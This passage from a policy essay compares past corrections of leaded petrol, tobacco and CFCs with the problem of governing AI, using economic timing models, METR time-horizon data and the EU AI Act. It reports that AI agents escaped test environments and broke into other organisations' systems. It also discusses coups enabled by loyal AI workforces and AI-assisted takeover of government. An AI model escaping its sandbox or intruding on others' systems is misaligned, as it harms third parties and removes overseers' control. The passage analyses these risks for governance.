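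Kehoe's sponsors had controlled nearly all the evidence on lead, so they could point to the lack of evidence of harm. Tobacco companies could not suppress Doll and Hill's findings, so they had to make settled results look disputed. This protected them for decades. The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The next year Congress required a mild warning on packets, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones on packets, an early case of preemption in an industry's favour. Smokers who sued lost, partly because the companies could argue that smokers had known the risk from the warning. By the early 1990s the industry had not paid damages to any smoker.

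In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The following month Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, received about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's files that a paralegal had secretly copied. In a 1963 document, the company's lawyer had called nicotine addictive. Researchers published analyses of the files in 1995, and the university put the files online.

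Also in May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies for what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. Suing on behalf of the state avoided the risk that a jury would blame the plaintiff for smoking. More than 40 other states followed. Liggett, the smallest of the big companies and the least able to bear a large verdict, settled separately and handed over documents. A trial in Minnesota made about 35 million pages public.

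In 1998 a bill to turn a proposed national settlement into law died in the Senate after the tobacco industry spent about $40 million on advertising against it. The industry could still defeat a bill, but it could not make dozens of elected attorneys general drop their cases. That November the largest companies settled with 46 states without Congress. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and close the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee. The other four states had already reached their own agreements.

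The settlement deserves less credit for the decline of smoking than its size suggests. The share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 24 per cent in 1998, through publicity, taxes and rules about where people could smoke. It has roughly halved since, helped by price rises that companies made to cover the payments. Because the payments depend on how many cigarettes people buy, the states gained a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003, when Philip Morris faced a $12 billion bond after an Illinois verdict and said it could not afford it, lawyers for many states asked the court to reduce the bond.

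### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why laws stuck for years sometimes pass within weeks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with officials and others who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he described three streams that usually develop separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work out in advance, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Specialists often develop their proposals for reasons that have little to do with the problem of the moment. A policy window opens when the streams come together, and people with a proposal ready must present it as a solution to the problem before attention moves on.

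The American drug law of 1962 shows that a crisis can help pass a bill that began as a response to a largely different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices. By June 1962 his opponents had stripped his bill of its strongest provisions. In July the *Washington Post* told the story of Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Women who took it in early pregnancy had given birth to children with missing or shortened limbs, around 10,000 of them worldwide. The manufacturer had meanwhile given American doctors more than two million tablets for supposed trials. Public alarm revived the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

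The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. But thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe, and Kelsey could already keep it off the market under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed about 100 people. Some of the 1962 provisions, such as stricter control of drug trials, did address what had gone wrong. Kefauver's measures against high prices were dropped. A disaster can therefore help pass the parts of a bill that seem to address it, but not the parts its author cared about most.

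Kingdon's account also explains the failure of 1925. The deaths at the lead plants drew attention to the problem and, for a while, created the political will to act, but nobody had a worked-out proposal. The Surgeon General could call a conference but had no power to forbid a fuel. Bridbord and Hanson point out that before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. By the time one did, its staff could use the anger about smog to act on lead as well.

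Britain had a window to act on leaded petrol in 1983. In 1981 the government had rejected unleaded petrol after its transport, energy and finance ministries defeated those for health and the environment. A campaign backed by a millionaire then made lead a public issue. In April 1983 an official commission recommended that all new cars run on unleaded fuel, and the government accepted within half an hour of publication, shortly before a general election. Britain still needed the agreement of the rest of the European Community. Germany agreed because it wanted catalytic converters to save its forests from air pollution, and a directive followed in 1985. The policy historian Nigel Haigh, whose account Needleman and Gee reprint, calls the timing pure chance.

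The theory is better at explaining the past than at forecasting. A historian can always find a problem, a proposal and some political will behind a law that passed, and can always say that one of them was missing when a law failed. The theory's practical lesson still holds, which is that advocates of a correction have to prepare their proposal beforehand because nobody can choose when the disaster or the election will come.

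### What reopens a closed window

The table collects the events that restarted a stalled correction in these cases, with the limits of each.

| What changed | Where it helped | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster | Thalidomide; the ozone hole | Attention fades. Leaded petrol returned within two years of the deaths in 1924 |
| Substitutes | CFC-free sprays, then new refrigerants | Firms may not develop a dearer product until they expect a rule |
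| A rival industry | Carmakers against lead makers | The rival wants only what it needs, such as unleaded fuel for new cars |
| Litigation | Court deadlines for the EPA; the states' tobacco suits | Industries sue as well. Ethyl's case held up the lead cuts until 1976 |
| Disclosed documents | Tobacco | Someone must be able to use them in court or in a legislature |
| Compensation | The ozone treaty's fund; a $10 billion payment to US tobacco growers from 2004 | Payments tied to sales can create a new vested interest |

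Substitutes, rival industries and compensation weaken resistance by leaving fewer people with something to lose or by giving a powerful group something to gain. Disasters and disclosures increase the pressure for a correction, but the effect soon wears off unless a law or an institution preserves it. Litigation moves the dispute to court, where an industry's campaign money and allies in the legislature have less influence.

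None of the three industries gave way to a single event. Removing lead from petrol took Patterson's evidence, a new agency, the carmakers' support and a favourable court. Support from a rival industry is probably the hardest of these to create deliberately, since the carmakers' interest in unleaded fuel came from a law with another purpose. The AI companies that paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 US elections are also rivals, but none of them needs a safety rule to sell its next product, as carmakers needed unleaded fuel to sell theirs.

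### Harm that a late correction cannot undo

Americans' blood lead levels fell quickly as lead was removed from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 per cent. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 78 per cent in the late 1970s to 4 per cent in the early 1990s. Reductions in the use of lead in food cans and paint also contributed.

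Phasing out leaded petrol did not reverse the damage already done, including the IQ points that exposed children had lost. A pooled analysis that Needleman and Gee cite found that children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about six IQ points lower than those with less than 1, and the average American child in 1976 had nearly 14. A 1985 EPA study estimated that as many as 5,000 Americans a year had died of heart disease caused by lead, according to Type Investigations (2000). Lead from exhausts also remains in city soil. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the worldwide evidence, calls the additive a catastrophe for global health.

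The toll from tobacco was larger. In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report, including 2.5 million non-smokers exposed to secondhand smoke. An earlier settlement would not have prevented all of these deaths, because many people would have smoked anyway.

CFCs continue to do harm after emissions stop. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so the fraction left *t* years after the last emission is roughly e^(−*t*/100), or about 61 per cent after 50 years. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level only around 2066, nearly 80 years after the treaty. Delay does more harm with a pollutant like this, because each extra year of production adds to a stock that nobody can remove.

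A late correction can therefore protect people born afterwards without helping those already harmed. It is reassuring only if the harm grows gradually and leaves society able to respond. This was true of leaded petrol, CFCs and tobacco, and of every other hazard whose correction historians have been able to describe. A technology that could kill most people, or permanently take away their power to change course, might do so before any disaster, lawsuit or rival industry could make correction possible again.

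## When it pays to act early and when to wait

If a late correction can't undo the harm, a society has a reason to act before it is sure of the danger. But acting on a false alarm also does harm, some of it hard to reverse. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and their models help show which facts decide it.

### The value of keeping an option open

The idea comes from two papers about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined whether to develop a wild area before anyone knows what the area is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

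A forest example, similar to one in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* but with different numbers, shows why. Farmland is worth 50 in each of two periods. The intact forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 200, perhaps because of a medicinal plant, and is otherwise worth 10. Clearing the forest now yields 100. Committing to keep it forever yields an expected 20 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 10 = 87, so clearing is better if the government must make a final choice now. But if it can wait, it can find out what the forest is worth and clear it only if the answer is 10. That yields an expected 20 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 115, the best of the three.

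A government that waited but learned nothing would get 87, so the information is worth 28. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that such information can be valuable even when waiting is the wrong choice. If farmland were worth 80 a period, the information would be worth 36, but clearing at once would still yield 160, compared with 136 for waiting. The OECD notes that waiting also gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

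Releasing a technology can be irreversible, like clearing a forest, and so can correcting it. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that lasting damage is a reason to act sooner, while money that a policy forces firms to spend and that they cannot recover, such as on cleaning equipment for power stations, is a reason to act later.

In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, a government can pay once to end emissions permanently, and the harm from pollution rises and falls unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act as soon as the harm avoided equals the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the harm avoided exceeds the cost by some margin. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no trend in the harm and a volatility of 20 per cent a year, the harm avoided must be twice the cost. This is a good argument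 against hasty, irreversible corrections, but a much weaker one against, say, a testing requirement that a legislature could repeal the following year.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, each sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

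yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the damage as well as the output the old technology would have produced.

Society learns only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* falls. If *μ* starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, *μ* is about 13 per cent after 10 quiet years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40.

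The best path is therefore gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the technology first, and riskier ones follow as *μ* falls and the new technology pulls ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman modelled a case with those starting numbers, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and an even chance of being stuck. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

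In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows along with the technology's capability. If a sector is stuck with a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at the technology's rate, the present value of that loss at the model's 4 per cent discount rate is 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, with the slower technology and 1 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 500, with the faster one. Second, fast growth puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

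The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5 per cent the two losses would be 42 and 83, a much smaller gap. The result also reverses when a disaster would do less damage than the technology's output is worth, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model therefore supports slowing down only for people who already think the possible damage is very large.

In the model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they ignore damage that falls on others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the sectors most dangerous to the public are the safest for their owners. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

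The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the absence of observed harm is evidence of safety. That is reasonable for harms that would appear soon, but not for harms as slow as the cancers caused by asbestos, where decades without a case would have been almost no evidence at all.

### Learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that we may learn nothing just by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that laboratories can test drugs and building materials well, but often can't show how people will respond to a technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial, then change behaviour once millions use it. If people discover harm only through use, delaying adoption postpones both the discovery and the benefits.

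Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of detecting harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. In an invented example, full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 28 per cent. Without learning, nobody should use it, because the average damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. The table gives the expected total for both periods if the planner acts sensibly on what they learn in the first.

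| First period | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No use, no testing | 0 | 0 |
| No use, but a laboratory test that detects half of harmful technologies | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Use by 43% of the economy | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Full use | 0.60 | −0.24 |

When use is reversible, releasing the technology everywhere is the best choice. The planner expects to lose 0.12 in the first period, but has a 72 per cent chance of finding that the technology is safe and gaining 1 in the second. When use is irreversible, full release is the worst choice and waiting for the laboratory results is the best. If no laboratory test existed, a partial release would be slightly better than no release. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about the logic than about how people learn of harm.

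Fisher and Hanemann considered the same dispute four decades earlier. They agreed that an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they thought that research could usually reveal what development would destroy, and that where it couldn't, a small amount of development might provide enough information.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can either permit a release or first require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. How well a trial works depends on how many users it takes to reveal the harm. A few dozen expert users might discover that a model helps hackers, but they couldn't show what it does to elections or schools.

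The line between testing and use can also blur, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

### When a later correction may be blocked

The planners in these models correct any harm they discover whenever it is technically possible. Nobody lobbies them or funds their opponents. Callander drops that assumption and describes a race between policymakers and industry. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance of being stuck stays the same however many sectors have adopted the technology. If it rose with adoption, as Callander's argument implies, Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly would be stronger and Gans's case for speed would be weaker.

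An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. Acting now costs 4 and removes the danger. Waiting reveals the truth before the harm occurs. If the technology is dangerous, correcting it then costs 10, but a correction is possible only with probability *q*. Industry resistance lowers *q*, and so does anything else that prevents a correction. The expected cost of waiting is

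0.1 × (10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 10 − 9*q*.

| Chance that a later correction is possible | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | Wait |
| 90% | 1.9 | Wait |
| 67% | 4.0 | No difference |
| 50% | 5.5 | Act now |
| 0% | 10.0 | Act now |

Waiting is better only if *q* exceeds two-thirds. An analyst who assumed that correction would always be possible would overlook this condition, because they would put the cost of waiting at 1 and see no reason to spend 4 on acting early.

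When *q* is low, a government may be able to raise it instead of acting now. Suppose that *q* is 50 per cent and some measure would lift it to 90 per cent. The cost of waiting would fall from 5.5 to 1.9, a saving of 3.6. But the government could already limit its cost to 4 by acting now, so the measure is worth taking only if it costs less than 4 − 1.9 = 2.1.

The example favours waiting because it assumes that the truth always comes out in time. If the chance of that were only 80 per cent, with no correction otherwise, *q* would have to exceed 83 per cent for waiting to be the better choice.

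### The case against acting early

An early restriction is sure to have drawbacks, but its benefits are uncertain. It may keep useful products from people who need them, aim at a danger that turns out not to matter, protect companies already in the market, and stay in force long after people recognize it as a mistake. Opponents of early regulation can therefore accept that AI may be dangerous and still expect early rules to do more harm than good.

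The benefits at stake could be large. Furman reports in an earlier essay, *Regulating AI: Six Principles and Their Consequences*, that estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. If a restriction delayed the whole gain by a year, US output would be roughly $34 billion to $340 billion a year lower for as long as the gains continued. Even a short delay, which Acemoglu and Lensman argue does little harm, could be fatal to someone with an illness that AI could have helped to cure. The mere prospect of a rule can also discourage inventors. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

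These figures are strongest as evidence against a general halt. A rule that makes a few developers test their strongest models before release would cause much less delay. The fall in implant patents is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the missing implants would have been safe and useful.

People who act early know less, so they may aim at the wrong target. Early critics of the motor car worried about dust, not lead. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, adds that a regulator who pushes developers away from one design may push them towards another whose harms nobody has yet been able to observe. Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand.

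Liability has the advantage that nobody has to predict the harm, but it deters a company only if the company expects to cause harm and to pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charges based on harm generally fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. A developer who sincerely thinks a product is safe has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Liability also depends on *q*, because a court has to be able to impose it later. American cigarette makers escaped it for decades. Even if a court did impose it, no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

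Early rules can also create the entrenchment they are supposed to prevent. Callander describes how the first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their technology. Later entrants then copy that technology to avoid a political fight, and better approaches go unexplored. Exempting small developers, as California's laws have tried to do, reduces this problem but doesn't help a newcomer that is about to outgrow the exemption. Waiting may not help either, because by Callander's argument the leading companies will have more influence over rules written later.

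The last objection is that restrictions can acquire vested interests too. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, a commentary, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the US law on environmental reviews that took effect in 1970. The commentary argues that the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning, yet serious attempts at reform came only recently.

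This could change the result of the worked example. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that nobody can repeal an unnecessary rule, which would add 8 to its cost. Since the technology is harmless nine times in ten, acting now would cost 4 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 8 = 5.8. Waiting would then cost slightly less, at 5.5, even when *q* = 50 per cent.

A rule's legal form partly determines how likely it is to last. A president can revoke an executive order at once, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend as a whole, but officials can change some key provisions without passing a new act. AI restrictions also have rich opponents who will press for repeal, so they may be easier to remove than rules that mainly hurt unorganised people. An expiry date would make a rule easier to remove, but it would also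 give the industry a scheduled chance to defeat a rule that had proved necessary.

### What people who disagree about AI are disputing

Two people can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about when to act. The table shows how high *q* must be for waiting to be the better choice in the worked example if the chance of harm or the cost of acting now is different. It leaves out the risk that a rule will be hard to repeal.

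| Cost of acting now | 5% chance of harm | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% | Waiting never wins |
| 4 | 22% | 67% | 89% |
| 8 | Waiting always wins | 22% | 67% |

If the chance of harm and the benefits lost by acting early both double, the choice between acting early and waiting stays the same. Someone who fears AI more but also expects more from it may therefore reach the same conclusion as someone who thinks both the fears and the hopes are exaggerated.

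Even AI's pioneers disagree about how likely it is to cause harm. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google to speak openly about AI's threats to humanity, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has called such concerns overblown. In a 2025 interview they quote, Sam Altman called the risks real but said the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Altman thus disagrees with LeCun about the danger and with advocates of delay about how people learn. His approach works only if someone can still act on what people learn from the products.

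People also disagree about whether lessons from today's AI will apply to later systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to set aside extra time for safety research. If today's findings remain useful, doing the research first is best. Waiting is better only if stronger systems would make the research more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, hazards that arise during the wait may outweigh the gain.

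Disputes about the benefits are partly about ordinary economics. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) traces the sharpest differences between forecasts to disagreement over what share of tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful. Researchers can measure all three as adoption proceeds, so this part of the dispute should narrow.

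The value of *q* is harder to estimate and depends on the correction. It is close to zero for withdrawing a model whose weights are already public, and higher for withdrawing one that runs only on its developer's servers. The political evidence is also mixed, since the AI industry has weakened state laws but has not gotten Congress to override them.

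## How long the window for AI may stay open

Whether anyone will still be able to correct AI in a few years depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast institutions act. The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI improves. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of how quickly institutions act, because the EU has taken it from proposal to enforcement.

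### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

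A model with a horizon of 27 hours would usually take much less time than a person to do a task of that length. It also isn't reliable on such tasks. If *β* were 1, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

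If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 6.7 times (24 / 3.6) while a government spent two years making a rule. It would grow about a hundredfold, to some 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. The table shows how much this growth depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
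| 5 months | 5 times | 28 times | 4,100 times |
| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 380 times |

The top right figure corresponds to tasks that would take one person more than a thousand years, so it is better read as a sign that the extrapolation has broken down than as a forecast. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of even months or years. Long projects usually involve working with other people, which METR's tasks at that time did not.

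The trend held up well when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10 per cent, horizons would still grow by a factor of between 67 and 170 over two years.

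Some tenfold increases in AI time horizons are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so it doesn't explain the recent acceleration.

### Why task length does not measure danger or power

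A hundredfold increase in the horizon would not make AI a hundred times as dangerous or its developers a hundred times as powerful. An hour's help with a pathogen could do more harm than a month of routine programming, and political power depends on money, votes and law. A formula for the length of the window therefore can't use the 3.6 months as a measure of how fast resistance grows.

METR's tasks also suit AI better than most work does, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually mark the answers. The METR author notes that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR has also begun to test judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

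Records of real work inside AI companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these records with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from staff giving the models tasks that nobody could have finished.

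A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on METR's tests, it would lag by about 18 months. That delay would be useful to a regulator, but not long. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing more slowly than the extrapolations. If so, the delay would keep getting longer.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

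| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on its content | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

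The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT 19 months later, while the EU was still negotiating, and Parliament and national governments added such rules to the Act. The slow process gave legislators time to notice a change they would have missed if they had finished sooner. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

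The EU has begun to apply the Act much faster than it passed it. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission's AI Office was looking into both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The investigations would then begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, or roughly one and a half of METR's doubling times.

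Opening an investigation doesn't correct anything, though. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree over whether the Act applies, because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission's enforcement can also be slow, as it has been in competition law. It opened a case over Google's shopping results in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

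### Why some opportunities close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the most developed argument for a short window. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and that the work done per unit of computing power grows about tenfold. The amount of research AI can do would then grow 25-fold a year, while human research grows by less than 5 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under a decade once AI does as much research as people do. At that pace, a two-year rule-making process would span 20 years of change, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would be compressed into 31 hours.

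They accept that many problems can wait until better AI can help with them, but they think some opportunities will be gone by then, partly because early rules can last. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Another is delay, because treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate and AI would not necessarily speed that up. Officials and chief executives also stay in their posts for years, so the people who will face the hardest decisions may already be in office. They will rely on what they already know about AI, because there may be no time to learn more.

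The last reason is that people find it easier to agree on fair rules while nobody knows who will benefit from unfair ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. The United States and China could each promise now to share the gains if it develops superintelligence first. A country that had already done so would have no reason to make that promise.

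An example with invented numbers shows how a country can lose its reason to share once it learns that it is likely to win. Two countries are racing for a prize, and the loser gets nothing. Each values a share *s* of the prize at √*s*, so the first tenth matters much more than the last. If their chances are even, racing is worth 0.5 to each and an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer to share. Once one country's chance of winning passes about 71 per cent, it would rather race than accept half.

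A less equal deal would still be possible. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept any share above 81 per cent, and its rival would accept anything above 1 per cent. In this example, the terms get steadily worse for the weaker side, but an agreement remains possible until the winner is certain. The example assumes that the winner keeps its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible.

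The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop a small group from using AI to take control of the government. Support will weaken as it becomes clearer who could belong to that group. This is already partly clear, because a handful of companies lead the field and their owners know they could be part of the group.

### How AI could strengthen its controllers

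Leaded petrol made its producers rich, but it didn't help them to run their companies or argue with regulators. AI could do both.

AI developers still depend heavily on their researchers. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and researchers could use the same power to demand caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They add that researchers should do so soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

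AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

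Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even if the number of chips stays fixed, and the research has to produce better models. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. Developers might still run short of computing power for experiments.

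Keeping models for internal use could also help controllers. Regulators and the public learn about AI mainly from products they can use. At the current pace, an internal model six months ahead of a company's public one would have a horizon about three times as long. The company could use it for research, political strategy or finding weaknesses in a proposed rule, while everyone else judged AI by the older model. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already worry about such models, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, but the public still can't see it.

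In the longer run, the people who control AI might need other people less. Governments and companies depend on workers, who can strike, leak documents or refuse orders, and elected governments also depend on voters. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that AI workforces "can be engineered for singular loyalty", which might make coups possible even in established democracies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power this way before AI could do so by itself, because people would start with some power.

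This is a prediction, and the slow adoption of AI by businesses is some evidence against it coming true soon. That evidence is weaker for AI developers, because a developer that wanted to be independent of its researchers would have to replace only a few thousand people rather than a country's workforce.

### The case for a long window

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. For example, they say that even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years unless governments reform them. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity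 and the internet.

They also doubt that METR-style tests show how close AI is to doing research alone. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, businesses and governments will take years to become dependent on AI, and correction will remain practical in the meantime. However, they don't say how long the window will last. If harm appears only when organisations use AI widely, slow adoption will also delay the evidence of harm. Their argument applies better to AI's effects on society than to a developer using its own model in its own laboratory, where few outside organisations can slow it down.

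Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act, as the votes against data centres showed. It works slowly, since Americans elect a new House of Representatives only every two years, but companies also hold back between elections if they expect the next one to go against them.

Rivalry between firms also helps. Several American companies are close to the frontier, and Chinese developers are some months behind. If a government withdrew one company's model, customers could switch to another, so no single company can credibly threaten to take AI away from a country that regulates it. But rivalry makes correction harder, because a correction has to bind every company, including those abroad.

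AI needs chips and electricity. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs permits and a connection to the grid. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China. CFG points out that satellites can identify major data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing. A government could therefore find and disconnect a data centre more easily than check whether a company was obeying a rule about training.

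Physical limits alone won't stop AI soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before hitting limits such as power shortages. At the recent growth rate of 4.5 times a year, that would take about six years. Governments' control over chips and power can keep the window open only if they are willing to use it.

### Forecasts and deadlines

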